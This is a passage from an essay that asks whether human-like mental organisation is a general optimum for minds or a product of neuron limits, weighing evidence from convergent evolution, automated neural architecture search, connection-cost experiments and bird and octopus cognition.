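The alternative to a proof is to search repeatedly and see whether the searches arrive at the same design. Agreement between them is more convincing if the searches are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that a better design exists and each search has an even chance of finding it. The chance that ten independent searches all miss it is 1 in 1,024. But suppose there is also a 30 per cent chance that the searchers share a blind spot, such as a type of design that none of them would think to try. The chance that all ten miss it is then slightly over 30 per cent, and a thousand more searches by the same people would barely reduce it.

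### When repetition counts as evidence

Biologists face the same problem with convergent evolution, in which different lineages separately evolve similar traits. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that if we could replay the history of life, it would turn out radically differently. His critics reply with long lists of traits that have evolved many times. Powell and Mariscal (2015), in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, argue that the number of repetitions means little by itself. Insects and spiders have evolved to mimic ants more than 70 times, but we can infer little from this about a world without ants. A streamlined body is much better evidence of a general rule, because animals with very different body plans have evolved it and the physics of moving through water explains why. For the same reason, a rough resemblance between very different animals can be stronger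 evidence than a close resemblance between relatives.

Even a trait that has evolved independently many times may not be useful. Losos (2011) notes in *Convergence, Adaptation, and Constraint* that many salamander species have separately gone from five toes to four. The number of toes depends partly on how many cells the limb bud contains, so a species that evolves a smaller body or larger cells can lose a toe as a side effect. The repeated loss may therefore reflect how salamanders develop rather than any advantage in having four toes. Similarly, artificial networks could resemble one another because they learn by the same method, rather than because their shared features are useful. Losos recommends testing directly whether a trait improves performance and whether natural selection favours it. The equivalent for a machine would be to remove the human-like feature, retrain the system with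 the same resources and see whether it does worse.

Convergence can still be valuable evidence. *Convergence as Evidence* (Currie 2013) argues that it is central to confirming that traits are adaptations. The paper analyses inferences that use the link between a trait and its environment in one lineage to explain the same trait in another. If dolphins have flippers because they swim, flippers in an extinct swimming reptile probably had the same use. An inference from brains to machines is weaker because the two work under different limits, and the question is whether that difference matters.

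Philosophers have also debated whether physically different systems can have the same mental states, a thesis known as multiple realisability. People and octopuses both seem to feel pain, for example, although their nervous systems differ greatly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* adds that when distant species evolve the same function separately, the physical structures behind it will probably differ. Species can therefore converge on an ability without converging on an architecture. Shapiro (2004) challenges multiple realisability by proposing that there are few ways to realise a human-like mind. Even if he is right, this helps the general-optimum hypothesis very little, because an employer in Bostrom's economy needs the accounts done, whether or not a human-like mind does them.

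Behaviour is an equally poor guide to a machine's internal structure. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) compares inferring structure from behaviour to opening one clock, finding a digital mechanism, and concluding that another clock must be digital because it keeps the same time. A language model that writes like a person may be organised quite differently, so researchers have to examine its internal structure.

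Researchers sometimes find that artificial networks represent things much as brains do. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation based on the idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions. In the networks it studies, each unit adds up its inputs and then applies a non-linear function, such as replacing negative totals with zero. Two networks are weakly aligned if mixing and rescaling the activity of one gives the activity of the other. They are strongly aligned if individual units match, apart from rescaling. Yamins and Nayebi prove that weak alignment in two successive layers forces strong alignment in the earlier one, provided that the task makes real use of every unit's non-linear function. This is because an arbitrary mixture of units would have its bends in the wrong places, so the next layers would not match.

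They then prove that if neither network has redundant units and their last layers align, their earlier layers align too, except in a vanishingly small set of cases. They conclude that convergence between brains and networks is "probably inevitable" for minimal solutions to hard tasks, but leave open whether real brains are minimal in this sense.

This striking result is about how few solutions there are, not how good they are. It also compares networks that share a general plan, in which information passes through a series of similar layers. A proof that two such networks will represent the world alike does little to support the general-optimum hypothesis, which is about which plan is best.

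*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation for the resemblance. An *Umwelt* is the part of the world that a creature can sense, understand and act on. A bee's includes ultraviolet light but not red. Bosch and colleagues propose that systems develop similar representations where their limits, goals and surroundings overlap, rather than because they are all approaching one ideal picture of the world. They expect the remaining differences between systems to be random errors if there is a single optimum, but systematic if overlap is the explanation, with systems that live under similar conditions forming clusters. Researchers can test this by training networks under less and less human conditions and seeing where the resemblance stops.

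### Automated architecture search

A computer program could in principle search for good designs without a human engineer's blind spots. Most such programs have chosen from a list of components that people drew up, which *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) identifies as a weakness of conventional methods. Newer systems let a language model rewrite the code itself. In a prototype by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent edits a training program, runs it for five minutes, and keeps the change if the resulting model predicts text better. This allows many more designs, but the time limit would rule out any design that learns slowly at first and does better with longer training.

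Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, ran 1,773 experiments with a system called ASI-ARCH to improve DeltaNet, a language-model design that needs less computation than the standard one to process long texts. They count 105 of the resulting designs as state of the art in their tests. The best of the five they trained at a larger scale scored 0.97 points above DeltaNet on average, while Mamba2, a strong human-made design, scored 0.34 points above DeltaNet. The successful designs tended to rely on convolutions, which combine neighbouring items, and gates, which control how much information flows along each path.

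Gates that direct information between specialised paths look a little like executive control, the first feature of human-like organisation. But the 105 designs came from one search that started from human ideas, so they are no more independent than the 70 cases of ant mimicry and don't amount to 105 separate discoveries in favour of the general-optimum hypothesis. The search began with one human design, and each new candidate modified one of the ten best so far. About 78 per cent of the successful designs found after the 900th experiment had a parent among the first 900. The system also used notes on about 100 research papers. When Xu and colleagues used a language model to trace the ideas in the 105 designs, it attributed 48.6 per cent to those papers, 44.8 per cent to the system's own experiments and only 6.6 per cent to original invention. The search also designed only a component of a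 language model, which is far less than a cognitive architecture.

The result also depends on the measure of efficiency. All the large models trained on the same amount of text, but the five new designs processed it 18 to 32 per cent more slowly than DeltaNet and used 42 to 99 per cent more memory. They made better use of data, but nobody has shown that they would still do better with equal computing time or money.

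A good test of the general-optimum hypothesis would be a search that starts from many unrelated designs and uses no human papers or data. It would run once with limits on wiring and energy like those neurons face, and once without them. If both runs kept arriving at human-like designs, that would be strong evidence for a general optimum.

### Three confounds

Human-made training data is the most obvious source of misleading results. People wrote the text that language models learn to predict, so imitating how people think may be a good way to predict it. A human-like structure in such a model may therefore have been copied from people rather than discovered independently. Image data has the same problem. Bosch and colleagues point out that people took most of the photographs used to train vision models, chose what to photograph and named the categories.

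Researchers can reduce the problem by training networks on data that people didn't create, such as weather records, or in simulated worlds, though people still choose the tasks. *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) proposes a narrower test, which would keep the data and architecture fixed, vary how conditions change during training, and measure whether networks become more brain-like when the changes are ones an animal would meet.

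Hardware can also favour some designs over others. Graphics chips are fast because they do many similar calculations at once, so a design that must finish each step before starting the next leaves most of the chip idle. ASI-ARCH stops any experiment that trains more than twice as slowly as DeltaNet. This saves money, but it could eliminate a design that would be efficient on a different chip. That is a confound for the general-optimum hypothesis, which is about all hardware, including chips that nobody has made yet. It isn't one for a company choosing a design to run on today's chips, because suiting the hardware is then part of being efficient.

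The last confound is unequal research effort. A design that thousands of engineers have spent years improving will probably beat one that a student has worked on for a summer, even if the student's design is better in principle. Bosch and colleagues note that studies of convergence mostly use convolutional networks and transformers, the design behind most language models, while alternatives such as recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back into themselves, remain relatively unexplored. A matched-budget comparison can equalise the tuning done for the experiment, but not the years of work before it. Measuring how fast each design improves with further effort may help, since a neglected design that is improving quickly may not have reached its limit.

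### How far the odds should move

Bayes' theorem shows how much these confounds matter. A finding multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by its probability if the first is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. The numbers here are illustrative, and for simplicity we leave out the never-optimal hypothesis. Suppose the odds start at 1 to 9 for general-optimum against neuron-only, which gives general-optimum a probability of 10 per cent. A researcher then looks for a particular human-like structure in a network.

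| Finding | Probability if general-optimum | Probability if neuron-only | New probability of general-optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure present, human text | 0.8 | 0.6 | 13% |
| Structure present, no human data | 0.8 | 0.2 | 31% |
| Structure absent, human text | 0.2 | 0.4 | 5% |
| Structure absent, no human data | 0.2 | 0.8 | 3% |

In the first case, the odds become (1/9) × (0.8/0.6) = 4/27, a probability of about 13 per cent. The structure was likely to appear under either hypothesis, so finding it changes little. Without human data, the odds become (1/9) × (0.8/0.2) = 4/9, a probability of about 31 per cent. The same structure is much stronger evidence here because it was unlikely under the neuron-only hypothesis.

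If a second, independent network trained without human data also developed the structure, the probability would rise to 64 per cent. But if the second network were so similar to the first that it was bound to give the same result, the probability would stay at 31 per cent.

The same method shows how much we should infer when nobody has found anything better. Suppose no machine of a different design can yet do everything a person does with fewer resources. Let s be the probability that efforts so far would have found such a design if one were possible. Their failure then multiplies the odds in favour of the general-optimum hypothesis by 1/(1 − s). Starting again from 10 per cent, the failure raises the probability to only 11 per cent if s is 0.1, but to 53 per cent if s is 0.9. A high value of s is hard to defend while engineers have thoroughly explored only a few families of designs.

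In some cases, observers would also see the same evidence whichever hypothesis was true. Bostrom's example is life's long record of success on Earth. Even if life died out early on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it arose, anyone able to wonder about this would live on one of the others. He uses the point against optimism about evolution, but it also applies to minds. The people asking which kind of mind is best would have human minds even if many better kinds were possible.

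The lack of a proof that human-like organisation is optimal is also weak evidence against the general-optimum hypothesis, because such proofs are so difficult that we would not expect to have one even if the hypothesis were true.

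## Which features of the human mind come from the limits of neurons?

In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) works out what kind of mind would cope best with three human limits: people have little time to learn, have a fixed amount of computing power, and cannot transfer the contents of one brain directly to another. He derives several familiar traits of human intelligence from these limits, and infers that a machine without the limits could lack the traits and still be intelligent.

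### Limited time, computation and communication

A human lifespan limits how much data a person can learn from. People had to learn to recognise dangers such as tigers from a few examples, because they would not have survived thousands of encounters. Even someone who spent an entire life learning would have less than a million hours of experience, whereas GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned from over 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Griffiths calculates that a person speaking at 150 words a minute, day and night, would need over 5,000 years to say that much.

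A learner with so little data needs strong inductive biases. These are all the factors other than data that influence what a learner concludes. A newborn gazelle can run shortly after birth because it inherits most of what it needs rather than learning it by trial and error. Griffiths suggests that evolution has, in effect, trained people in advance on much more data. Engineers can often collect more data instead, and he notes that this tends to be easier and more successful than designing good biases.

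Lifespan also affects how much a learner should explore. Suppose a diner knows a restaurant worth 6 points a visit. A new one has a one-in-four chance of being worth 10 and is otherwise worth 2, so a first visit is worth 4 on average, 2 points less than the old restaurant. If the new one is good, the diner gains 4 points on every later visit, which averages out to 1 point per later visit given the one-in-four chance. Trying the new restaurant is therefore worthwhile only if more than two later visits remain. Griffiths therefore expects people to explore when young and to rely on what they know when older. The calculation changes when minds can share what they find. If a thousand copies of a machine can use the result of one trial, the trial is worthwhile even when each copy will face the choice only once more.

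People work through subgoals because their computation is limited. A mind with enough computing power could plan all the way to its final goal without them. Go experts have found some AI systems' moves alien because the moves serve no recognisable goal and offer only a small expected advantage many moves later.

Griffiths's other example is the Rubik's cube. Researchers used careful analysis and a great deal of computing to show that every arrangement is at most 20 moves from the solution. The fastest human methods take about 50 moves. They pass through intermediate goals, such as completing one side, and use a few dozen to a few hundred memorised sequences that fit in a short booklet. The shortest solutions have so little structure that Griffiths describes them as entries in a gigantic look-up table.

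However, such a table would fill about 43 million one-terabyte drives even at one byte per arrangement, because the cube has about 43 quintillion arrangements. A machine with an ordinary amount of storage would need shortcuts too, though perhaps not the ones in the booklet. Limited computation therefore explains how heavily people rely on subgoals better than it explains why they use subgoals at all.

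Griffiths attributes teaching, language and the institutions that preserve knowledge to limits on human communication. If a mind could send its experience to another copy of itself, its death might not be a bad outcome, because the copy would keep what it had learned. People can't do this, so they explain, write and divide up work among specialists. A group of machines that exchanged data directly could do without most of these activities.

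A machine that faces the same limits as people may need the same traits, and Griffiths doesn't conclude that machines should always differ from people. Software that adapts to a new user has to learn from a few examples, or the user will give up on it. A space probe faces all three limits because it must act without help, on little power, over a slow, low-bandwidth link to Earth. But most machines can draw on outside power, concentrate on one kind of task or wait for instructions, so few face all the limits that people do.

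Griffiths's derivations show that a trait helps under a limit, but they don't prove that it would be useless without the limit. The limits also can't be the whole explanation, since Griffiths himself says that all vertebrates share them, yet only people have language. And they are limits of animals more than of neurons. One of Bostrom's uploads would have the same pattern of connections as a human brain, but it could live indefinitely and copy itself. To learn what neurons contribute, we have to look at their physical properties.

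### Speed, wiring and the genome

Neurons send information slowly. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that a neuron sends about 2 bits with each spike, the brief electrical pulse by which most neurons signal. A typical neuron in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, fires only a few times a second, so it sends about 10 bits per second. Slow parts favour a design in which many of them work at once, as they do in the visual system. The retina sends a million signals in parallel to the brain, where the primary visual cortex has about 10,000 similar modules, each analysing a small patch of the scene.

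Wiring is the next constraint. The human brain has about 100 billion neurons and more than 100,000 kilometres of connections, according to the review *Evolution of the human brain*. It has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the junctions between neurons, or about a thousand per neuron. If every neuron connected to every other and the average connection stayed the same length, the wiring would be about a light-year long. No computer could connect each of 100 billion parts to all the others either, so any large system has to leave out nearly all the possible connections.

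The genome limits brains much more tightly than anything comparable limits software. It has about 3 billion bases, each of four possible kinds, so it holds at most 6 billion bits. Zheng and Meister estimate that specifying the strength of every synapse would take 5 bits each, or 500 trillion bits in all, about 80,000 times more than the genome can hold. Genes therefore have to supply wiring rules that apply many times over and leave the rest to learning. The retina's many millions of neurons, for instance, belong to only about 100 types, and the genes specify connections by type. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, calls this limit the genomic bottleneck.

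Biology may have needed this method because genomes are small. Engineers don't face that limit, since they can copy every connection strength from one trained network into the next, but they use the same method because it leaves far fewer strengths to learn. Convolutional networks, which recognise images, apply one set of connection strengths at every position in the picture.

### Ten bits per second

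Deliberate thought is very different from vision. Zheng and Meister estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, no faster than a single neuron. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so someone who takes one of 1,024 equally likely actions every second has a rate of 10 bits per second, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. In general the rate is

I = H(A) − H(A|C),

where H(A) is the uncertainty about the person's next action, measured in bits, and H(A|C) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the task and everything that has happened so far. Subtracting it removes random variation. An expert typist, for example, strikes about ten keys a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about 1 bit, which makes 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister collected similar figures for many other activities.

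| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 12 |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

The highest figures are several times the headline estimate, but that difference is small compared with the gap that Zheng and Meister want to explain. The light-sensitive cone cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, over 100 million times as much as the typist uses.

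The definition of an action matters more. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain–computer interfaces, points out that the measure ignores blinking or pressing a key slightly harder, because neither changes the text. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the rate would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious signals that people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. He still called the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight". His objection limits the estimate to deliberate choice, where human-like organisation has its narrow serial channel.

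The limits of neurons don't seem to explain why people think only one thought at a time. Because neurons are slow, the brain would gain from thinking many thoughts at once, just as it gains from processing many parts of a scene at once. Neurons are not too noisy either, since a single one in a monkey's cortex can distinguish two images as precisely as the whole monkey does. There is also no obvious shortage of neurons. Zheng and Meister cite a simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons that reproduces many features of simple decision-making, and hundreds of such circuits would fit in a square millimetre of cortex. A chess player would benefit greatly from examining a hundred lines of play at once, but even grandmasters examine them one at a time.

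Zheng and Meister discuss the possibility that the narrow channel was inherited from early nervous systems, which steered an animal towards food or away from danger. The animal was in one place and could move in only one direction at a time, so it had to make only one decision at a time. If abstract thought later took over this machinery, it would have inherited the restriction. The narrow channel would then support the never-optimal hypothesis, because neurons could have done better. But this is a conjecture, and Meister told Scientific American that people's inability to think in parallel is "a deep mystery". The brain may also do more than it appears to. Making tea involves 45 brief subtasks, each with its own flow of information from the senses to the muscles, and Zheng and Meister suggest that much of the brain's machinery may be for switching between them.

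Whatever the cause, the low rate shows how severe Griffiths's limit on communication is. Zheng and Meister calculate that a person who memorised information day and night for 100 years would acquire about 30 billion bits. Dictating it all at 10 bits per second would take another century, whereas a computer link carrying a billion bits per second could transfer it in 30 seconds.

But a faster link might do little for a mind that was otherwise human. Elon Musk has said that his company Neuralink aims to connect brains to computers at high bandwidth. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would still communicate at about 10 bits per second, and that a telephone would work as well. This matters for Bostrom's suggestion that high-bandwidth links between brains could change which kind of mind is best. Two uploads that each deliberate at 10 bits per second would gain little from a gigabit connection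 between their trains of thought. They might gain much more if engineers connected earlier stages of processing, such as their visual systems, or also increased the bandwidth inside each mind.

### Charging networks for their connections

In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2012) tested whether penalising connections affects how a network is organised. They evolved small artificial networks, with and without the penalty, to detect whether both halves of an eight-pixel input, four pixels on the left and four on the right, contained an "object", meaning one of certain patterns. Each run had a population of 1,000 networks and lasted 25,000 generations. Networks that performed better tended to leave more offspring, with random changes to their connections.

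Clune and colleagues ran two versions of the experiment 50 times each. In the first, selection depended only on how many of the 256 possible images a network classified correctly. In the second, it also favoured networks with short connections, though it took length into account only a quarter of the time. They compared the modularity of the best network from each run using a score called Q, which is high when connections fall within clusters more often than they would by chance.

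| Result | Accuracy only | Accuracy and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median modularity (Q) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Median accuracy | 98% | 100% |
| Median generations to adapt to a new task | 65 | 3 |

The last of these results comes from a test in which networks that already detected perfectly whether both halves contained an object had to switch to detecting whether either half did. The modular networks adapted faster because they could keep their left and right detectors and change only how they combined their outputs.

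Clune and colleagues also ruled out other explanations. Replacing the connection cost with a random number did not have the same effect, so the benefit did not come merely from having a second goal. Making mutations ten times as likely to remove a connection as to add one did not produce modules either. Basing the cost on the number of connections instead of their length gave similar results. The cost also raised modularity, though by less, on a task that doesn't divide into parts.

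Penalising connections improved accuracy by helping evolution find a perfect network, probably because the penalty favoured smaller networks with fewer connections to adjust. A constraint can't improve the best possible design, and in a separate search Clune and colleagues found perfect networks that had little modularity and would have incurred a high penalty. A feature can therefore be worth having because it makes good designs easier to find and change, even if the best design lacks it.

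This gives some support to *Less is More* (Cohen, Hinaut and colleagues, 2025), which argues that the brain's limits promote compact codes and the division of problems into parts, and that AI designers should impose similar limits on purpose. The paper argues from neuroscience and child development and doesn't compare systems with and without the limits. If it is right, machines might benefit from some human-like features even on hardware that doesn't require them. But designers would have to choose the limits carefully, since a limit that helps the search find good designs for one task could exclude them for another.

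A penalty on connections can divide a network into modules. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015) reports that the penalty also leads networks to nest modules inside larger ones. Without it, networks did not become hierarchical even when the task was hierarchical.

These networks were tiny, with at most 14 units between the inputs and the output in the pixel task, and they evolved but did not learn. The lack of learning matters because Clune and colleagues mention an earlier case in which a preference for short connections made learning networks more modular, but another researcher could not reproduce the effect with other learning methods. A 2023 experiment by Jascha Achterberg and colleagues makes the general result more credible. They trained networks whose units had positions in a simulated space, and discouraged long connections. The networks became modular as they learned and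 developed other features found in primate brains.

Connections use resources in computer chips as well as in brains, however. *The elements of flexibility for task-performing systems* (2022), a review, describes a search for designs of on-chip communication networks. Giving more weight to cost in that search produced more modular designs. The simulations therefore show that modules suit systems whose connections use a lot of resources. These include brains and machines in which moving data between parts uses a lot of resources.

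### Causes that don't depend on biology

Modules can also arise without a penalty for connections. In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved networks while repeatedly changing the goal. The goals shared subproblems but combined them differently. For example, two goals might require recognising the same patterns but combining the answers in different ways. Networks with changing goals became modular and adapted quickly, whereas those with a fixed goal did neither.

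Clune and colleagues found that penalizing connections alone produced about as much modularity as changing goals did at their most effective, and that combining the two produced more. Changing goals had less effect when the changes were too slow. It is uncertain how many natural environments change often enough and in the right way to produce modularity, though bacteria whose surroundings change more often do have more modular metabolic networks.

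Designers have a reason to build modular machines on any hardware if the machines' tasks keep changing and the new tasks reuse parts of the old ones. Much of the work in a varied economy is probably like this. Designers have less reason to make a machine modular if it will only ever do one task.

Sebastian Musslick, Jonathan Cohen and colleagues argue that any network, biological or not, also faces a trade-off between sharing representations and doing two things at once. For example, a machine might say the names of objects it sees and write down words it hears. If both tasks use the same store of 1,000 words, the machine has to learn each word only once. But if it sees a dog while hearing "cat", both words become active in the store, with nothing to indicate which to say and which to write. Two separate stores would remove the confusion, but the machine would have to learn 2,000 entries.

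The trade-off may help to explain why people think serially despite having billions of neurons. Noise and a shortage of neurons do not explain this. The trade-off is an incomplete explanation, because it predicts that tasks that share nothing should not interfere with each other, whereas Zheng and Meister describe deliberate thought as strictly serial. A machine can avoid the trade-off by duplicating its store after learning, but it then needs twice the memory and has to pass on anything that one copy learns later.

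### What would remain without neurons

Of the five features of human-like organisation, the inability to copy the contents of an individual's mind depends most directly on biology. Machines that can copy one another have much less need to learn everything for themselves, but this doesn't settle whether each machine should have all its abilities bundled together.

Humans' ability to learn from little data comes more from their short and dangerous lives than from the limits of neurons. A machine that can gather as much data as it needs, or receive what another machine has learned, needs this ability less. The ability is still useful when data is scarce for everyone, as in some areas of physics, or when a person expects the machine to learn quickly.

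Machine minds would probably have specialised parts too, since the need to limit connections and changing goals both favour them, and machines can face either. The case for executive control is weaker because none of these simulations produced anything that sets goals or directs attention. A mind needs some way to settle conflicts when its parts compete for one body or one set of representations, so a machine with several bodies or many copies might need less central control than a person.

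Storage limits don't explain why people have separate memory systems. Zheng and Meister estimate that the synapses have room for 500 trillion bits, while the genome and a century of learning could supply at most about 36 billion. That is over 10,000 times the capacity the brain would need if it stored information perfectly efficiently. Separate systems may still help with retrieval or prevent new learning from damaging old memories, but those benefits would depend on how a system learns, so machines that learn the same way could also have them.

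The narrow serial channel is the hardest feature to trace to neurons, even though it looks like a defect of biological hardware. If it exists because the brain evolved to control a single body, designers have no reason to copy it. If it comes from sharing representations between tasks, any machine that learns by sharing them will have some version of the channel, and how narrow it is will depend on how many duplicate representations designers are willing to include.

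## Do other intelligent animals share our organisation?

Intelligence has evolved in several groups of animals, and we can treat each as a separate search for a good mind built from neurons. Crows and parrots, the best-studied example outside the mammals, last shared an ancestor with us about 320 million years ago. Living reptiles descend from the same ancestor but have shown nothing like the abilities of the cleverest birds and mammals, so birds and mammals probably became clever independently. Octopuses are much more distant relatives, so they are a more independent test, but biologists know less about what they can do.

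### What crows and parrots can do

Western scrub jays remember what food they hid, where, and how long ago. If another bird watched them hide it, they come back and move it. In *Cognition without Cortex*, Güntürkün and Bugnyar (2016) compare findings like these with results from monkeys and apes. They judge crows and parrots to be on a par with primates, though the details vary from test to test. Crows and ravens will wait three to six minutes to exchange food for something better but at most 20 seconds to get more of the same, while chimpanzees and macaques wait three or four minutes for a larger amount. Large-billed crows can judge how well they did on a memory test but, unlike rhesus monkeys, cannot predict how well they will do.

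Later experiments cast doubt on critics' suspicion that these birds were brilliant at hiding food but at little else. Ravens will turn down a small reward and take a tool instead, which they use the next day to get a larger reward. *Why birds are smart* (Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose, 2024) reports that ravens also matched chimpanzees and orang-utans on a set of tests designed for primates, except in spatial skills.

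Animals' errors are more informative than their scores, because two animals can get the same score by thinking in different ways. Young crows go through the same stages as children in learning that hidden objects still exist, and make the same mistakes. Pigeons, like monkeys, find it harder to tell two numbers apart when the numbers are closer together. These parallels suggest that the birds' methods resemble ours, at least in simple tasks.

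### Similar functions, different anatomy

Birds and mammals both think largely with the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain. In mammals most of it forms the neocortex, a sheet of cells in six layers, while in birds it forms clusters of cells with no obvious layers. Crows and parrots manage complex cognition without a layered cortex, so Güntürkün and Bugnyar conclude that such cognition doesn't require one. Anatomists had long assumed that higher thought needed a neocortex and that birds were therefore incapable of it. Researchers have, however, found layers and columns in parts of the bird pallium that handle sight and hearing. Güntürkün and colleagues regard a layered cortex as ideal for processing sensory information but unnecessary for complex thought.

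Executive control is the clearest example of one function having two locations. It depends on the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, in mammals and on the nidopallium caudolaterale, at the back, in birds. Damage to the bird area impairs working memory and the other abilities that depend on the prefrontal cortex in mammals. In both areas, some neurons keep firing while the animal holds something in mind, and there is a dense supply of dopamine, a chemical that helps maintain the memory. Because the two areas are at opposite ends of the forebrain, Güntürkün and Bugnyar think they may be a spectacular case of convergent evolution. Ruhr University Bochum's *What makes birds so smart* (2024) adds that birds and mammals keep several items in mind at once through similar, flexible patterns of activity.

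This is good evidence that executive control and working memory suit brains made of neurons, since both seem to have evolved twice. It is weaker evidence for the narrow serial channel, because working memory doesn't have to be small.

The overall pattern of connections is also similar in birds and mammals. The pigeon is the only bird for which researchers have mapped the network of connections between forebrain regions. *Connectomes*, a review of such maps, describes modules and highly connected hubs in the pigeon's network, and mammals' networks have them too. But Güntürkün and colleagues point out that many species have these features, whether or not the species are clever, probably because the features make communication within a brain efficient. We may therefore learn more from them about the resources that wiring requires than about intelligence.

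Bird brains also differ from ours in neuron density. In 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues counted neurons by dissolving brain tissue and counting the cell nuclei in samples of the liquid. They found that songbirds and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of similar size, with a larger share of them in the forebrain. A rook's brain weighs the same as a marmoset's but has three times as many neurons in the pallium. *Bird brains*, a commentary on these findings, suggests that flight favoured light brains that could still do a great deal.

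If so, birds had to keep their brains light in a way that apes did not. A chimpanzee's brain weighs about 400 grams, and no crow's or parrot's weighs more than about 25. An ape's brain therefore probably doesn't achieve as much per gram as a brain made of neurons could. But neuron size isn't one of the five features of human-like organisation, so an animal could have smaller, more densely packed neurons and still have a mind organised like ours.

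Density doesn't fully explain the birds' performance either. A raven has about 1.2 billion neurons in the pallium and a chimpanzee about 7.4 billion, six times as many. Crows do have roughly as many neurons in their associative areas (those between the senses and the muscles) as chimpanzees have in the prefrontal cortex, but Güntürkün and colleagues admit that this comparison isn't entirely fair, because mammals also have associative neurons elsewhere. Pigeons have far fewer neurons than crows, yet according to *Apes, feathered apes, and pigeons* (2017), they are closer to crows and primates in ability than their neuron counts would lead one to expect.

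Güntürkün and colleagues propose that four features may be "hard to replace" in any brain capable of complex cognition: many associative neurons, an executive area, a dense supply of dopamine to the associative areas, and flexible activity in working memory. Two lineages, birds and mammals, are a small sample for such a claim. Pigeons, which provided much of the early evidence for the executive area, also learn abstract rules much more slowly than crows. So even if complex cognition requires an executive area, having one doesn't explain why some birds are more intelligent than others.

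### Did the circuits evolve separately?

The parallels count as two evolutionary searches only if birds and mammals did not inherit them from their common ancestor. Much of the argument concerns a three-station circuit that both groups use to process sensory signals. Input neurons receive the signals from the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. Integrator neurons combine them, and output neurons send the results to other parts of the brain. Three papers published together in *Science* in February 2025 report research on the origins of this circuit and its cells.

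*Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* compared how sensory circuits form in chicks, geckos and mice. The researchers injected a chemical that cells absorb when they copy their DNA, which marks the neurons born at that time. They later checked where the marked neurons ended up. In mice, the input neurons form after some other neurons of the cortex, and the last neurons to form become integrators. In the chick circuit most like the mouse's, the input neurons form first, and the last neurons to form take no part in sensory processing. The two circuits also grow from different regions of the embryo. Geckos have one circuit that forms in the mouse's order and another that forms in the chick's.

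These differences matter because inherited circuits normally develop in the same way across species. The cerebellum's circuit, for instance, forms in much the same order in all these groups. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues conclude that the sensory circuits evolved separately, though they cannot rule out a common origin. They also simulated the growth of both circuits and found that the different schedules led to similar spontaneous activity. They speculate that the circuits became alike because both had to be efficient under the same physical limits, as the neuron-only hypothesis would predict.

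Marco Grillo, a member of the team, compares the circuits to the wings of birds and bats in Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025). The comparison is apt because the wings evolved separately, but both from an inherited forelimb. The other two papers report inherited parts in the brain as well.

*Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, by Bastienne Zaremba and colleagues at Heidelberg University, catalogues the types of cell in the chicken pallium and compares them with those of mice and reptiles. Most types of inhibitory neuron, which quieten other neurons, are common to all three, as are the excitatory neurons of the hippocampus, a region involved in memory. Most other excitatory neurons have diverged, but some neurons in the mesopallium, one of the clusters in the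 bird pallium, resemble neurons in the deep layers of the neocortex. Zaremba says in Heidelberg University's *Complex Evolution* (2025) that these probably have a common origin, which calls existing theories into question.

Nikolai Hecker, Niklas Kempynck and colleagues found the same resemblance by another method in *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*. They used human, mouse and chicken data to train neural networks to recognise the stretches of DNA that switch genes on in each type of brain cell. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues also saw the resemblance, but place these cells outside the basic three-station circuit. The three papers are therefore compatible if birds and mammals separately evolved their circuits from a partly inherited set of cell types.

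| Feature | Shared function | Shared anatomy | Likely reason for the similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive control | Yes | No, opposite ends of the forebrain | Separate evolution |
| Working memory | Yes | Similar activity in different areas | Separate evolution |
| Three-station sensory circuit | Yes | Similar connections, different development | Probably separate evolution |
| Hippocampus | Yes | Similar types of neuron | Inheritance |

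Birds and mammals are thus only partly independent examples of how intelligence evolved. Their shared ancestry affects the evidence for the five features unequally. Both groups inherited the hippocampus rather than evolving it separately. Because the hippocampus helps people remember facts and events, part of the human division between memory systems may be older than the split between birds and mammals.

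### Octopuses

The last common ancestor of octopuses and vertebrates lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had a very simple nervous system. An octopus has about 500 million neurons, and roughly two thirds of them are in its arms. Each arm has about 40 million, nearly as many as the brain has outside the large lobes that process vision. The nerves between the arms and the brain contain far fewer fibres than the arms have neurons, so the brain cannot supervise everything the arms do.

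In 2001 Germán Sumbre and colleagues cut the connection between an octopus's arm and its brain and then stimulated the arm. The arm extended almost exactly as it does when an intact octopus reaches for something, with a bend travelling towards the tip. Apparently the brain needs to send only a general command, and the arm's own nerves produce the details of the movement. Vertebrates do this too, though to a lesser degree. A cat can make stepping movements on a treadmill after its spinal cord has been cut off from its brain.

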